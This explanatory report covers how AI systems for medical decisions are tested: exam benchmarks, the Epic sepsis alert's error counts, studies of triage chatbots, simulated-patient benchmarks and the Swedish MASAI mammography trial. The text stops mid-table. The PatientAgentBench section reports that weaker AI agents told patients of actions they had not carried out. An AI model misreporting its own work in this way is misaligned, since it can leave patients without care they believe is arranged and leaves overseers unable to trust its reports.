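# Testing AI systems that make medical, care and welfare decisions

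## Why a decision needs different tests from an answer

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are now used in decisions about people's health, care and income. Some renew prescriptions or advise people whether to go to hospital. Others review requests for insured treatment, summarise the records that social workers rely on, or pick out benefit claims for investigation. Many newer systems run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write replies to what people type. Older ones are mostly statistical models that calculate a risk score from a person's data. Testing such a system means finding out whether it does its job safely and accurately, and whether anyone can be held responsible for its mistakes.

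Most published tests measure something narrower than decision-making. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI. Nearly half tested the models with exam-style questions, and only 5% used data from real patients.

An exam question about chest pain gives the patient's age, blood pressure and blood results, then offers four diagnoses, of which one is right. A nurse at the front desk of an emergency department has no such list, and the patient may have forgotten to mention a drug. The nurse can ask another question, fetch a doctor, or let the patient wait an hour. Sending home someone with a heart attack may kill them, while keeping someone with heartburn takes up a bed for the night, but an exam would mark both mistakes the same. Somebody also has to answer for the decision afterwards, and Adam Rodman, a Boston physician who studies these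 systems, says that no formal framework for accountability exists for AI diagnoses (Angelo, 2026, *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*).

A useful test starts from the system's intended use, meaning the exact decision, users, setting and degree of autonomy for which the developer offers it. A model may be good enough to draft a letter that a doctor reads before signing, but not to send the same letter without a doctor reading it.

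### Exams, conversations and task lists

A conversational benchmark is a fixed set of health questions or chats on which researchers score a model's written answers. The best known is MedQA, which copies the American medical licensing exam. Its English test set has 1,273 questions, each with four options and one reference answer, so a computer can mark it. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested 28 model set-ups on the full set. The best MedQA score rose from 60.2% in 2022 to 94.7% in 2026, according to *From Small to Large* (2026), though other researchers put the top score nearer 99%. Either way, the test now hardly separates good models from better ones. The best score on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research papers, is lower and has risen only from 81.2% to 81.6% since 2023.

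High MedQA scores are also less robust than they look. In one experiment that Handler recounts, researchers rewrote standard questions so that the correct option became "none of the other answers". The accuracy of leading systems dropped, in some cases by more than a third, even though the medical content was the same. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and found that the order of the options affected some models' answers, with small models affected most. Questions based on real clinical records are harder still. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest models scored about 60% on MR-Bench, which draws on such records. Several models that had improved on MedQA after extra medical training did worse on MR-Bench than the general models they were built from.

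OpenAI's HealthBench comes closer to the way people use chatbots. It contains 5,000 health conversations and was built with the help of 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries. The model under test writes the next reply in a conversation. A second language model then checks that reply against a rubric, which is a list written by physicians of what a good answer to that conversation should contain or avoid. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the average scores of leading models doubled within a year but that worst-case performance was a third lower. Replies remained unreliable in emergencies and where the model should have asked for more information. For a decision, worst-case performance matters more than the average because a patient usually gets only one reply.

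In HealthBench, the model cannot ask a question and wait for the answer, and long, cautious replies score highest. Nobody acts on the replies, so the score cannot show whether a frightened person would have understood them. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) add in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* that the questions are hypothetical and that a rubric defines a good reply in advance.

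MedHELM tries to cover everyday medical work. Its developers drew up a list of 121 tasks in five categories, had 29 clinicians check it, and matched it with 37 benchmarks, 12 of them new and built on electronic health records. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) reports results for nine models, all now old. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.74 to 0.85 for writing clinical notes, 0.76 to 0.89 for communicating with patients, and only 0.53 to 0.63 for administration and workflow, which includes billing codes and scheduling. The lower scores are evidence against assuming that paperwork is the safe place to start. But 15 of the 22 subcategories each rest on a single benchmark, and the researchers did not systematically test whether models can identify when they are uncertain. That ability matters most in a system that makes decisions, because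 it has to hand uncertain cases to a person.

MedHELM uses a jury of three language models to score free-text tasks. On 56 answers, the jury agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other (0.47 against 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement). A larger study by Feng and colleagues was less reassuring. They had 149 physicians compare answers to 620 questions that doctors had put to a clinical search tool, then gave the same pairs to three language models. The models generally ranked the same system first as the physicians did, but ordered the others differently. Even when the models' judgments were pooled, their rankings had practically no correlation with the physicians' (−0.07). With only four systems to rank, that correlation could easily change, but it is still a reason for caution about a score that no clinician has checked.

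### A model and doctors on the same cases

The most thorough comparison with doctors appeared in the journal *Science* in April 2026. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 models with hundreds of physicians on six sets of problems, five of which were written cases. On questions about how to manage a patient, for example, the model's median score was 89%, against 34% for physicians who had the usual reference works.

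For the sixth experiment, the researchers took the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of a large Boston hospital. They cut off each record at three points: arrival, the first examination by a doctor, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, o1 and two experienced physicians listed up to five possible diagnoses from the same text. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and when asked to guess, they nearly always said they could not tell. On arrival, when the records held the least information, o1 had its widest lead: its list contained the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, against 55.3% and 50.0% for the two doctors. By admission, the figures were 81.6%, 78.9% and 69.7%.

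This is good evidence that a model can offer a useful second opinion from written records, but weaker evidence about emergency care. Someone had already decided what to ask each patient and what to write down, so part of the work was done before the model began. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, because emergency decisions are mostly about urgency, where the patient goes next and immediate treatment. The two doctors were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. In a separate set of teaching cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses that must not be missed. A diagnosis score also carries no penalty for suggesting unnecessary tests, which Brodeur has said the models tend to do, according to Angelo.

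In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that the paper doesn't analyse the patients for whom the model fails, who might be mostly old people or people who speak little English. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, found that every model they tested failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time, which seems to contradict the emergency result. The models did name the final diagnosis well once the data were complete. The marking may explain part of the difference, because Brodeur and colleagues gave credit when one entry out of five was right or very close, which is an easier standard than requiring the whole list to be appropriate.

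Newer models have replaced o1 and would probably score higher on the same cases, but higher scores would not close these gaps, because the gaps come from the task rather than the model. Brodeur and colleagues call for prospective trials, which follow patients forward from when a tool is first used.

### Counting the errors of a sepsis alert

A single accuracy figure can hide the errors that matter, as an older system for scoring sepsis risk shows. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells hospital record software, released a model that gave every inpatient a sepsis score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals switched it on. In a study published in 2021, University of Michigan researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, counting a score of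 6 or more as an alert.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system catches. The model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 33%. Specificity is the share of non-cases for which the system raises no alert, which was 29,775 of 35,903, or 83%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right, which was 843 of 6,971, or 12%, so about seven in eight alerts were wrong. The model raised an alert for 18% of all stays.

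The system produced so many false alarms despite a specificity of 83% because sepsis is rare. Only 6.6% of the stays involved it, so even a modest error rate among the other patients produces more false alerts than true ones. With the same sensitivity and specificity in a ward where 30% of patients had sepsis, about 45% of alerts would be right. Predictive value depends on where a system is used, so a hospital cannot rely on the figure in a brochure.

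The model did better than chance. An alarm that went off at random for 18% of patients would have caught 18% of the sepsis cases, and the model caught nearly twice that. But doctors had already spotted many of those patients. Only 183 of the people it flagged had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 alerts.

Researchers often summarize such results with the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. University of Michigan researchers found an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model, while Epic's own fact sheet had given 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Epic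 had used billing codes, which one of the researchers called imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. His team used clinical criteria as well. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis may have come from doctors who already suspected it.

These findings concern version 1, which many hospitals no longer use. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the second version, released by Epic in November 2022, which hospitals train on their own past patients using a clinical definition of sepsis. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 and more than 100 organisations still used version 1, according to Epic figures reported by Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation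 of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Their study followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. When the researchers set the alert level to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% of alerts were correct at Michigan and 20% to 26% elsewhere. At Michigan, that is nearly twice the share of cases caught in the 2021 study, with about the same proportion of false alarms, though the two studies define sepsis differently.

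The score threshold that gave 60% sensitivity was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected, or get more alerts than its staff could handle.

### The sequence of tests in medicine

Medicine has an established sequence of tests. Testers follow it in order because each stage costs more than the one before and because, from supervised use onward, the system can affect real patients.

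| Stage | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Can the system pick out the right cases in records from the past? |
| External validation | Does it still do so for people and sites that played no part in building it? |
| Silent trial | Does it work on live cases, with data as they arrive, while nobody sees or acts on the output? |
| Supervised use | What do staff do with the output when they are free to overrule it? |
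| Randomised trial | Do people fare better with the system than without it, when chance decides who gets it? |
| Monitoring after release | Does it keep working as patients, staff and software change? |

The first Epic model reached hundreds of hospitals before outsiders published a large external validation. Its performance varied widely between hospitals, which testing at a single site could not have shown. When other hospitals checked it, the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

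Skipping the silent trial can also lead researchers to count false alerts as correct. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care, so version 2 was live while they measured it. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that the researchers used. To check for this effect, they compared sepsis rates before and after the switch. They found no significant change, which is reassuring but does not rule the effect out.

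Monitoring matters because conditions can change after a model is finished. When COVID-19 arrived, two dozen American hospitals began seeing different patients while their sepsis alert software stayed the same. The number of alerts jumped, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

Most newer systems are still near the top of the table. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, mapped 557 studies of medical agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps and use other software to do it. Most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations and old records. Randomised trials that measure what happens to patients are scarce, though researchers have run one in Kenyan clinics. The sequence also needs changes outside the hospital ward. A robot that lifts people has to pass physical tests too,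 and welfare offices have had to work out their own version, as Amsterdam did for a model meant to detect welfare fraud.

### What to measure, and who acts on it

Even a randomised trial can measure the wrong thing. A process measure records how well the work was done, such as how soon a patient with sepsis received antibiotics. An outcome measure records what then happened to the person, such as whether they survived or, for someone claiming a benefit, whether the money came. A process measure can improve when outcomes do not. An alert that speeds up antibiotics for everyone it flags improves the process measure, even though, at Michigan's predictive value, most of those people would not have had sepsis.

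Researchers rely on process measures because detecting a change in deaths can require a very large trial. In the Michigan part of the 2026 study, 97 of 1,345 sepsis patients died in hospital, or 7.2%. If an alert cut that to 6.2%, the standard formula shows that a trial would need roughly 10,000 sepsis patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting them at that hospital's rate would take about five years. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure the effect on deaths. The model is used in 731 hospitals and its accuracy is well documented, but this study does not show whether it affects survival. Handler sees the same temptation with chatbots for patients, whose sellers may prefer to count engagement or short-term process measures.

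There is usually a person between an AI's output and the outcome, and developers often point to that person as the safeguard. But people tend to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them enough, which is called automation bias. In several studies that Handler cites, clinicians followed wrong AI recommendations even when they could have detected the error, and they made worse decisions than they would have without AI. Angelo mentions another study, in which 67% of physicians who had first advised against treating a patient changed their minds after an AI suggested treatment. That figure alone does not show whether the physicians took good advice or deferred too much, because that depends on how often the AI was right.

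Results in the *Science* paper suggest that the effect is hard to predict. On the management cases, physicians with access to GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 41%, GPT-4 alone scored 42%, and physicians without it scored 34%. Xing suspects that the doctors were deferring to the machine. But on a set of diagnostic cases in the same paper, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, doctors who could use it 76%, and doctors without it 74%, so the doctors seem to have made little use of a tool that was outperforming them. Frequent false alarms can make staff rely on a tool even less, until they stop reading its alerts at all. Neither the model's score nor the doctor's shows how well the two will perform together, so a hospital that plans to use them together has to test them together.

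## Chatbots that tell the public how urgently to seek care

Someone at home who asks a chatbot about a sudden headache usually lacks the training a doctor would use to check its advice, but still has to decide whether to wait, book an appointment or call an ambulance. Clinicians call this decision triage. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than a person needs, and over-triage means recommending more. In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published two studies of chatbots in this role. In one, members of the public used a chatbot to work through a medical problem. In the other, researchers typed in written cases themselves and counted the wrong answers.

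### What people do with a chatbot's help

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,298 UK adults, led from the University of Oxford. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed which of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance, was right for each. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that a sensible person might consider.

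Participants imagined that they had the symptoms, chose an action and named the medical conditions that led them to choose it. They were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers.

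Given the full text of a scenario, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group identified the right action about as often as the chatbot users did, and was better at identifying conditions. Its odds of identifying a relevant condition (the share who did, divided by the share who did not) were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that nearly half of the control group identified one.

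A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, although the models named one at least 91% of the time when they saw the whole scenario. Participants had often left out information. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely and found that the opening message was incomplete in 16. In only seven of those 16 did the person mention further symptoms later.

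Information was also lost at the end, when about half of the people whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition did not include one in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of those were right. Of the conditions participants wrote down, 39% were right, so people were hardly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

The models caused some of the errors. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. When tested without users, the models also chose the right action only slightly more than half the time, so perfect communication would not have made users' choices reliable.

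The participants were not ill, and a person in real pain might describe it better or worse. The models tested date from 2024, and OpenAI told OPB that it has since corrected some of the problems (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026). Newer models score higher on medical exams, but exam scores poorly predicted how well users did in this experiment. In several scenarios, a model correctly answered more than 80% of exam questions on the same conditions while its users scored below 20%. Only repeating the experiment with people could show how much has changed.

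### Sixty cases in sixteen versions

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Two days later a team at Mount Sinai, a hospital group and medical school in New York, began testing it. Their study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), used a factorial vignette test. In this kind of test, researchers write short cases, or vignettes, and change a few details that should not affect the answer, trying them in every combination.

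The team varied four details, each with two settings: whether the patient was white or Black, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether the patient passed on someone else's opinion of the symptoms, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made it hard to get care. This gave 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of each vignette. The team wrote 30 cases, each with and without test results, which made 60 vignettes and 960 prompts. Since the medical facts stay the same across the 16 versions, a consistent difference in the answers must come from the changed detail. The design is also efficient, because every answer counts towards all four comparisons.

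ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each case: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct level for each case from published guidelines. In half of the cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

The most quoted result on the changed details concerns those borderline vignettes. When the patient added a remark, such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses, against 8 of 240 without a remark. The published odds ratio is 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), which comes from a statistical model that compares each case with itself. The raw counts give about 4.5. The effect is real on either figure, but it is milder than it sounds, because 30 of the 32 shifted answers were still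 medically acceptable. Some of the remarks were false alarms rather than reassurance, and only 21 of all 40 shifts went towards less urgent care. In the clear-cut urgent and emergency cases, under-triage was slightly lower with a remark than without one, a difference that could easily be chance. The test therefore gives no evidence that such remarks make the chatbot miss emergencies.

Race and sex made no significant difference. However, the data are consistent with an under-triage rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients, so the test cannot rule out a bias large enough to matter.

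### How many emergencies lie behind 52%

Headlines reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, or 33 of 64 responses. Those 64 responses came from two medical situations: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The researchers also ran four textbook emergencies as a separate check, and the supplement to Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper gives the count for each.

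| Emergency | What the prompt contained | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | Symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | Symptoms and test results | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms and test results | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis, torn aorta | Both versions | 0 of 128 |

Asking about the same asthma attack 32 times shows how consistently the chatbot gets that case wrong, but it tests only one emergency. A referee made much the same point in the published peer reviews of Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper, saying that if the variations hardly change the output, the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times". If the researchers had chosen stroke instead of asthma for the main test, the rate of missed emergencies would have been 5 of 64, or 8%. Across all six emergencies, it is 33 of 192, or 17%.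 None of these percentages estimates how often the chatbot misses emergencies in general, because the cases were not a random sample of the emergencies people have.

The asthma result is still useful as a description of one fault. In its explanations, the chatbot noted that a raised carbon dioxide level was an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, then played it down because he could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy said in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the tool struggled when the danger was not immediately obvious.

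Of the patients who could have stayed at home, ChatGPT Health told 65% to see a doctor and none to go to an emergency department. The share told to see a doctor was 34% when the prompt included test results and 95% when it didn't, and most people asking from home have no test results.

The team also tested a banner that links users to a suicide crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, the banner appeared all 16 times when the prompt described only symptoms, and never when it also included normal blood results, which have no bearing on the risk. Girish Nadkarni, a senior member of the team, described the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts for all seven suicide scenarios support the weaker conclusion that the banner was erratic, which is still a serious fault in a safety feature. It appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients who had a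 method in mind (17%) and in 25 of 128 responses to those who did not (20%).

### The dispute over the answer format

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Digital Health Insights, the company also said it built the tool for longer conversations, in which users add context by answering follow-up questions. The Mount Sinai prompt prevented this by requiring the chatbot to answer with a single letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, and choose even if it would normally ask questions.

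Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that their cases were clear and complete, so real patients would probably get worse advice. The Oxford transcripts confirm that people omit a lot. But a chatbot that is allowed to ask questions can recover some of what a patient has omitted, and the Mount Sinai test has no data on whether ChatGPT Health does this.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) at Macquarie University in Sydney tested the objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the basic version of the 60 published vignettes, and varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer separately. A physician checked that the versions rewritten in a patient's style kept the medical facts. When the models answered freely, two of the six sorted all the answers into the four levels. The table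 gives the results for the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's style | One letter only | 21% |

The models did worse when they answered freely than when they had to pick a letter, which suggests that the letter format didn't cause the failures. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, the same team found the reverse. Three of five models usually or always missed the emergency when they had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care every time when they answered freely. The team concluded then that natural conversation corrects the failures, but it no longer claims this is true in general.

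Much of the 50% seems to come from reducing a paragraph of advice to one of four categories. A typical free answer to the ketoacidosis case told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The scoring models usually classified that as "24 to 48 hours". Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of free answers gave conditional advice like this and 37% asked the patient a question. In real use the patient would reply, but a single-message test ends before they can. The models may also have given different advice in different formats, and the experiment cannot separate that from the effect of the scoring.

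The models failed one case, an asthma attack, in every format. When the description gave only symptoms, they recommended the emergency department in at most a third of their answers. The Macquarie team's reviewing physician did not think the case clearly needed an emergency department, but the three Mount Sinai physicians, citing asthma guidelines, thought it did. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses in the original study, so most of its headline result depends on which view is right.

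OpenAI is therefore right that 52% is not the rate at which its users get dangerous advice. But this doesn't show that the tool is safe. The Macquarie team could not test ChatGPT Health itself because OpenAI does not offer it in Australia. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose an experiment that would help settle the matter. Researchers would write the patient's replies in advance, let the chatbot ask its questions, and score only its final advice.

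### The same test on OpenEvidence, and tests of other models

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, ran the 960 Mount Sinai prompts through OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors that looks up medical sources before it answers. In emergencies, 12.5% of its responses recommended care that was not urgent enough, all of them for versions of the prompts without test results. Remarks from friends had no detectable effect. OpenEvidence sent 68% of the stay-at-home cases to a doctor, so it was no better than ChatGPT Health with minor complaints.

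OpenEvidence also declined to give any triage level in 65 responses, all to minor cases without test results. Jia and colleagues count these refusals separately, which is sensible because a refusal may prompt one person to call a doctor and another to give up. The comparison with ChatGPT Health has the same weakness as the original test, because it too relies on asthma and ketoacidosis. The test also gave OpenEvidence patient messages, which a tool for doctors doesn't usually receive.

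A test of psychiatric triage used a much wider range of emergencies. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 112 cases, including 28 emergencies, and had a psychiatrist check them. The 15 chatbots under-triaged the emergency in 23 of 415 responses, or 5.5%, with a confidence interval from 1.8% to 15.9%. All 23 responses recommended assessment within 24 to 48 hours and came with a high-confidence rating, so a user would have had no warning that the advice was wrong.

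Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. They correctly rated only about 20% of the cases that needed assessment within a week. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, since two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time. Newer models were not consistently better at recognising emergencies. In four pairs of older and newer models from the same family, the share of emergencies recognised changed by +7, −4, 0 and +4 percentage points. The messages sent to the chatbots were more than 500 words long and contained every relevant fact, and few people in a crisis could write one like that.

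The rate of missed urgent cases can also vary considerably between models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended less urgent care than was needed in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. These figures can't be used to measure progress since January, because the cases, the prompts and the doctors who set the correct answers all differ.

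### Whether a language model can play the patient

Testing chatbots with real people is slow and expensive. A cheaper method is to have a second language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this with their own ten scenarios, a rare direct check of the method. They gave GPT-4o a scenario, told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and had it consult the same three models that the participants had used. They ran 300 of these conversations.

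The simulated patients did better than the real ones, choosing the right action 57% of the time and naming a relevant condition 61% of the time. They also varied much less than real people given the same scenario and model. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. How often simulated patients chose the right action in a scenario was only weakly related to how often real people did, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. A developer relying on the simulation would have expected too much success and looked for problems in the wrong scenarios.

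That was one patient model from 2024 with a short instruction, and better simulations are possible. *PatientAgentBench*, published by researchers at Amazon in July 2026 (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues), gives each simulated patient a personality, a health record and often several illnesses and drugs. The system under test is an agent in a mock clinic, with 15 tools for jobs such as booking appointments, handling prescriptions and starting video consultations. Ten models each went through the same 1,200 scenarios, for a total of 12,000 conversations.

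A panel of language models scored every conversation against 102 criteria. To check the panel, the researchers had clinicians score some of the same conversations on the five-point scale. The panel scored within one point of the clinicians 79% to 93% of the time, at least as close as the clinicians came to one another.

The models differed most on triage, which the weakest passed in 32% of conversations and the strongest in 88%. In a typical failure, the model carried out an administrative request without asking about symptoms. Vatanparvar and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical agents that both use the booking tool correctly and so would score the same on a test that checked only the booking. One just makes the appointment, while the other asks how bad the symptoms are, notices a risky combination of drugs and moves the patient to an urgent video call.

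The weakest models also reported actions they had not carried out. A patient who believes a repeat prescription is on its way may stop looking for one, so this error can do harm even if the medical advice is sound. Researchers can catch it in a mock clinic by comparing what the agent told the patient with what it did. The strongest models failed on safety or on carrying out tasks in only 1% to 3% of cases. Those failures included relying on tool results without checking them and leaving out crisis contacts in an emergency.

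These findings are useful because an agent that invents a booking for a cooperative simulated patient has a fault, however real patients behave. The pass rates are harder to apply to real use. Clinicians judged whether the profiles and conversations were realistic, but conversations can look realistic to a doctor without reflecting how often real patients forget a symptom or ignore the advice. Simulated patients are therefore better suited to finding faults before release than to predicting how the public will fare.

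### Real patients before a real appointment

Little is known about what happens to people after they take a chatbot's advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026), a systematic review, found four studies of older, rule-based tools with safe triage rates of 81% to 97.6%. Those studies measured safety using technical proxies rather than harm to patients.

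In October 2026, Google Research published *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues), which followed people with real health concerns for 14 days. It analysed 866 conversations with 802 American adults. The chatbot helped people prepare for a medical visit they already wanted to make, which is an easier task than triage. The study randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with detailed instructions for preparing a patient or to a control chatbot with minimal instructions. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

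After the conversation, 73.8% of the preparation chatbot's users who answered a survey felt ready for their visit, compared with 57.0% in the control group. Clinicians who did not know which chatbot they were reading rated 67.2% of its conversations as comprehensive throughout, compared with 50.6% of the control group's. They rated more than 90% of conversations in both groups well on safety, with no significant difference between the groups. But patients' opinions did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, so a company that tracks only user satisfaction could miss a decline in medical quality.

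The absolute figures probably overstate how well both chatbots perform. Clinicians read only completed conversations, and 42% of people's conversations ended early. The participants were Android users who had volunteered for research, and the study excluded pregnant women and people with known mental health disorders. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it shows the value of better instructions but not whether using AI helps at all.

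The 14-day survey was meant to find out whether the preparation helped during the visit. Only 59 of the 95 respondents had seen a clinician in the meantime. Of these, 33 of 46 in the preparation group and 9 of 13 in the control group had raised the topics they had prepared. With so few people, only a very large difference could have been statistically significant. The researchers did not ask the patients' doctors how the visits went or track the patients' health afterwards.

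## Breast cancer screening in Sweden

Researchers know far more about what happens to women after an AI system has helped to examine their mammograms (breast X-rays). In the Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a team led by Kristina Lång of Lund University randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI, then counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed over the next two years. The team published a safety check in 2023, a fuller count of the cancers found at screening in 2025, and the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

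### Which mammograms get a second reader

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for screening every 18 months to two years. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and if they suspect cancer they recall the woman for more tests. The second reader finds some cancers that the first misses, but nearly all images are normal, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes how MASAI used software to decide which mammograms got a second reader. Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Transpara also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more. It flagged roughly the top 1% as extra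 high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the alarm was obviously false.

A radiologist still looked at every image and made every decision to recall. The danger was that the software might give a cancer a low score. Only one radiologist would then look for it, and that radiologist could see the score. Some designs hide the AI's output at first to limit automation bias. Lång and colleagues showed the scores because they wanted to use that bias. They expected high scores to make radiologists look harder and low scores to make them less likely to recall healthy women.

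At the time of the safety check, 92% of the women in the AI group had had their mammograms read by only one radiologist. Radiologists had found 208 cancers among the 2,875 women who scored 10, or one in 14, and only six among the 30,464 who scored 1 to 7. The sorting worked for the cancers that radiologists found, but these figures don't include any they missed.

### Random assignment of women and readers

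The hospital's image archive assigned each examination to a group after the radiographer took the pictures, so neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which group she was in. Only 127 of the first 80,160 women opted out, so the participants closely resembled the people who normally come for screening.

The radiologists knew which group they were reading for, since they could see the AI's scores. Before each session they rolled a die and read for the control group on 1 to 3 or the AI group on 4 to 6. This kept the best readers, or those keenest on AI, from choosing one group. The only exception was that radiologists with two years' experience or less could not read alone, which affected one of the 16.

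The team's plan also allowed it to halt the trial after 80,000 women if single reading had cut the cancer detection rate in the AI group to 3 per 1,000. The actual rate was 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 in the control group.

### Why finding more cancers is not enough

The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some grow quickly after a mammogram that showed no sign of cancer, but in about 20% to 30% of cases, researchers find highly suspicious signs when they re-examine the earlier images. Interval cancers are more aggressive and more often fatal than those found at screening, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. If the software had wrongly taken a second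 reader away from many women with cancer, the harm would have appeared as a higher rate of interval cancers.

The table combines counts from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues).

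| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
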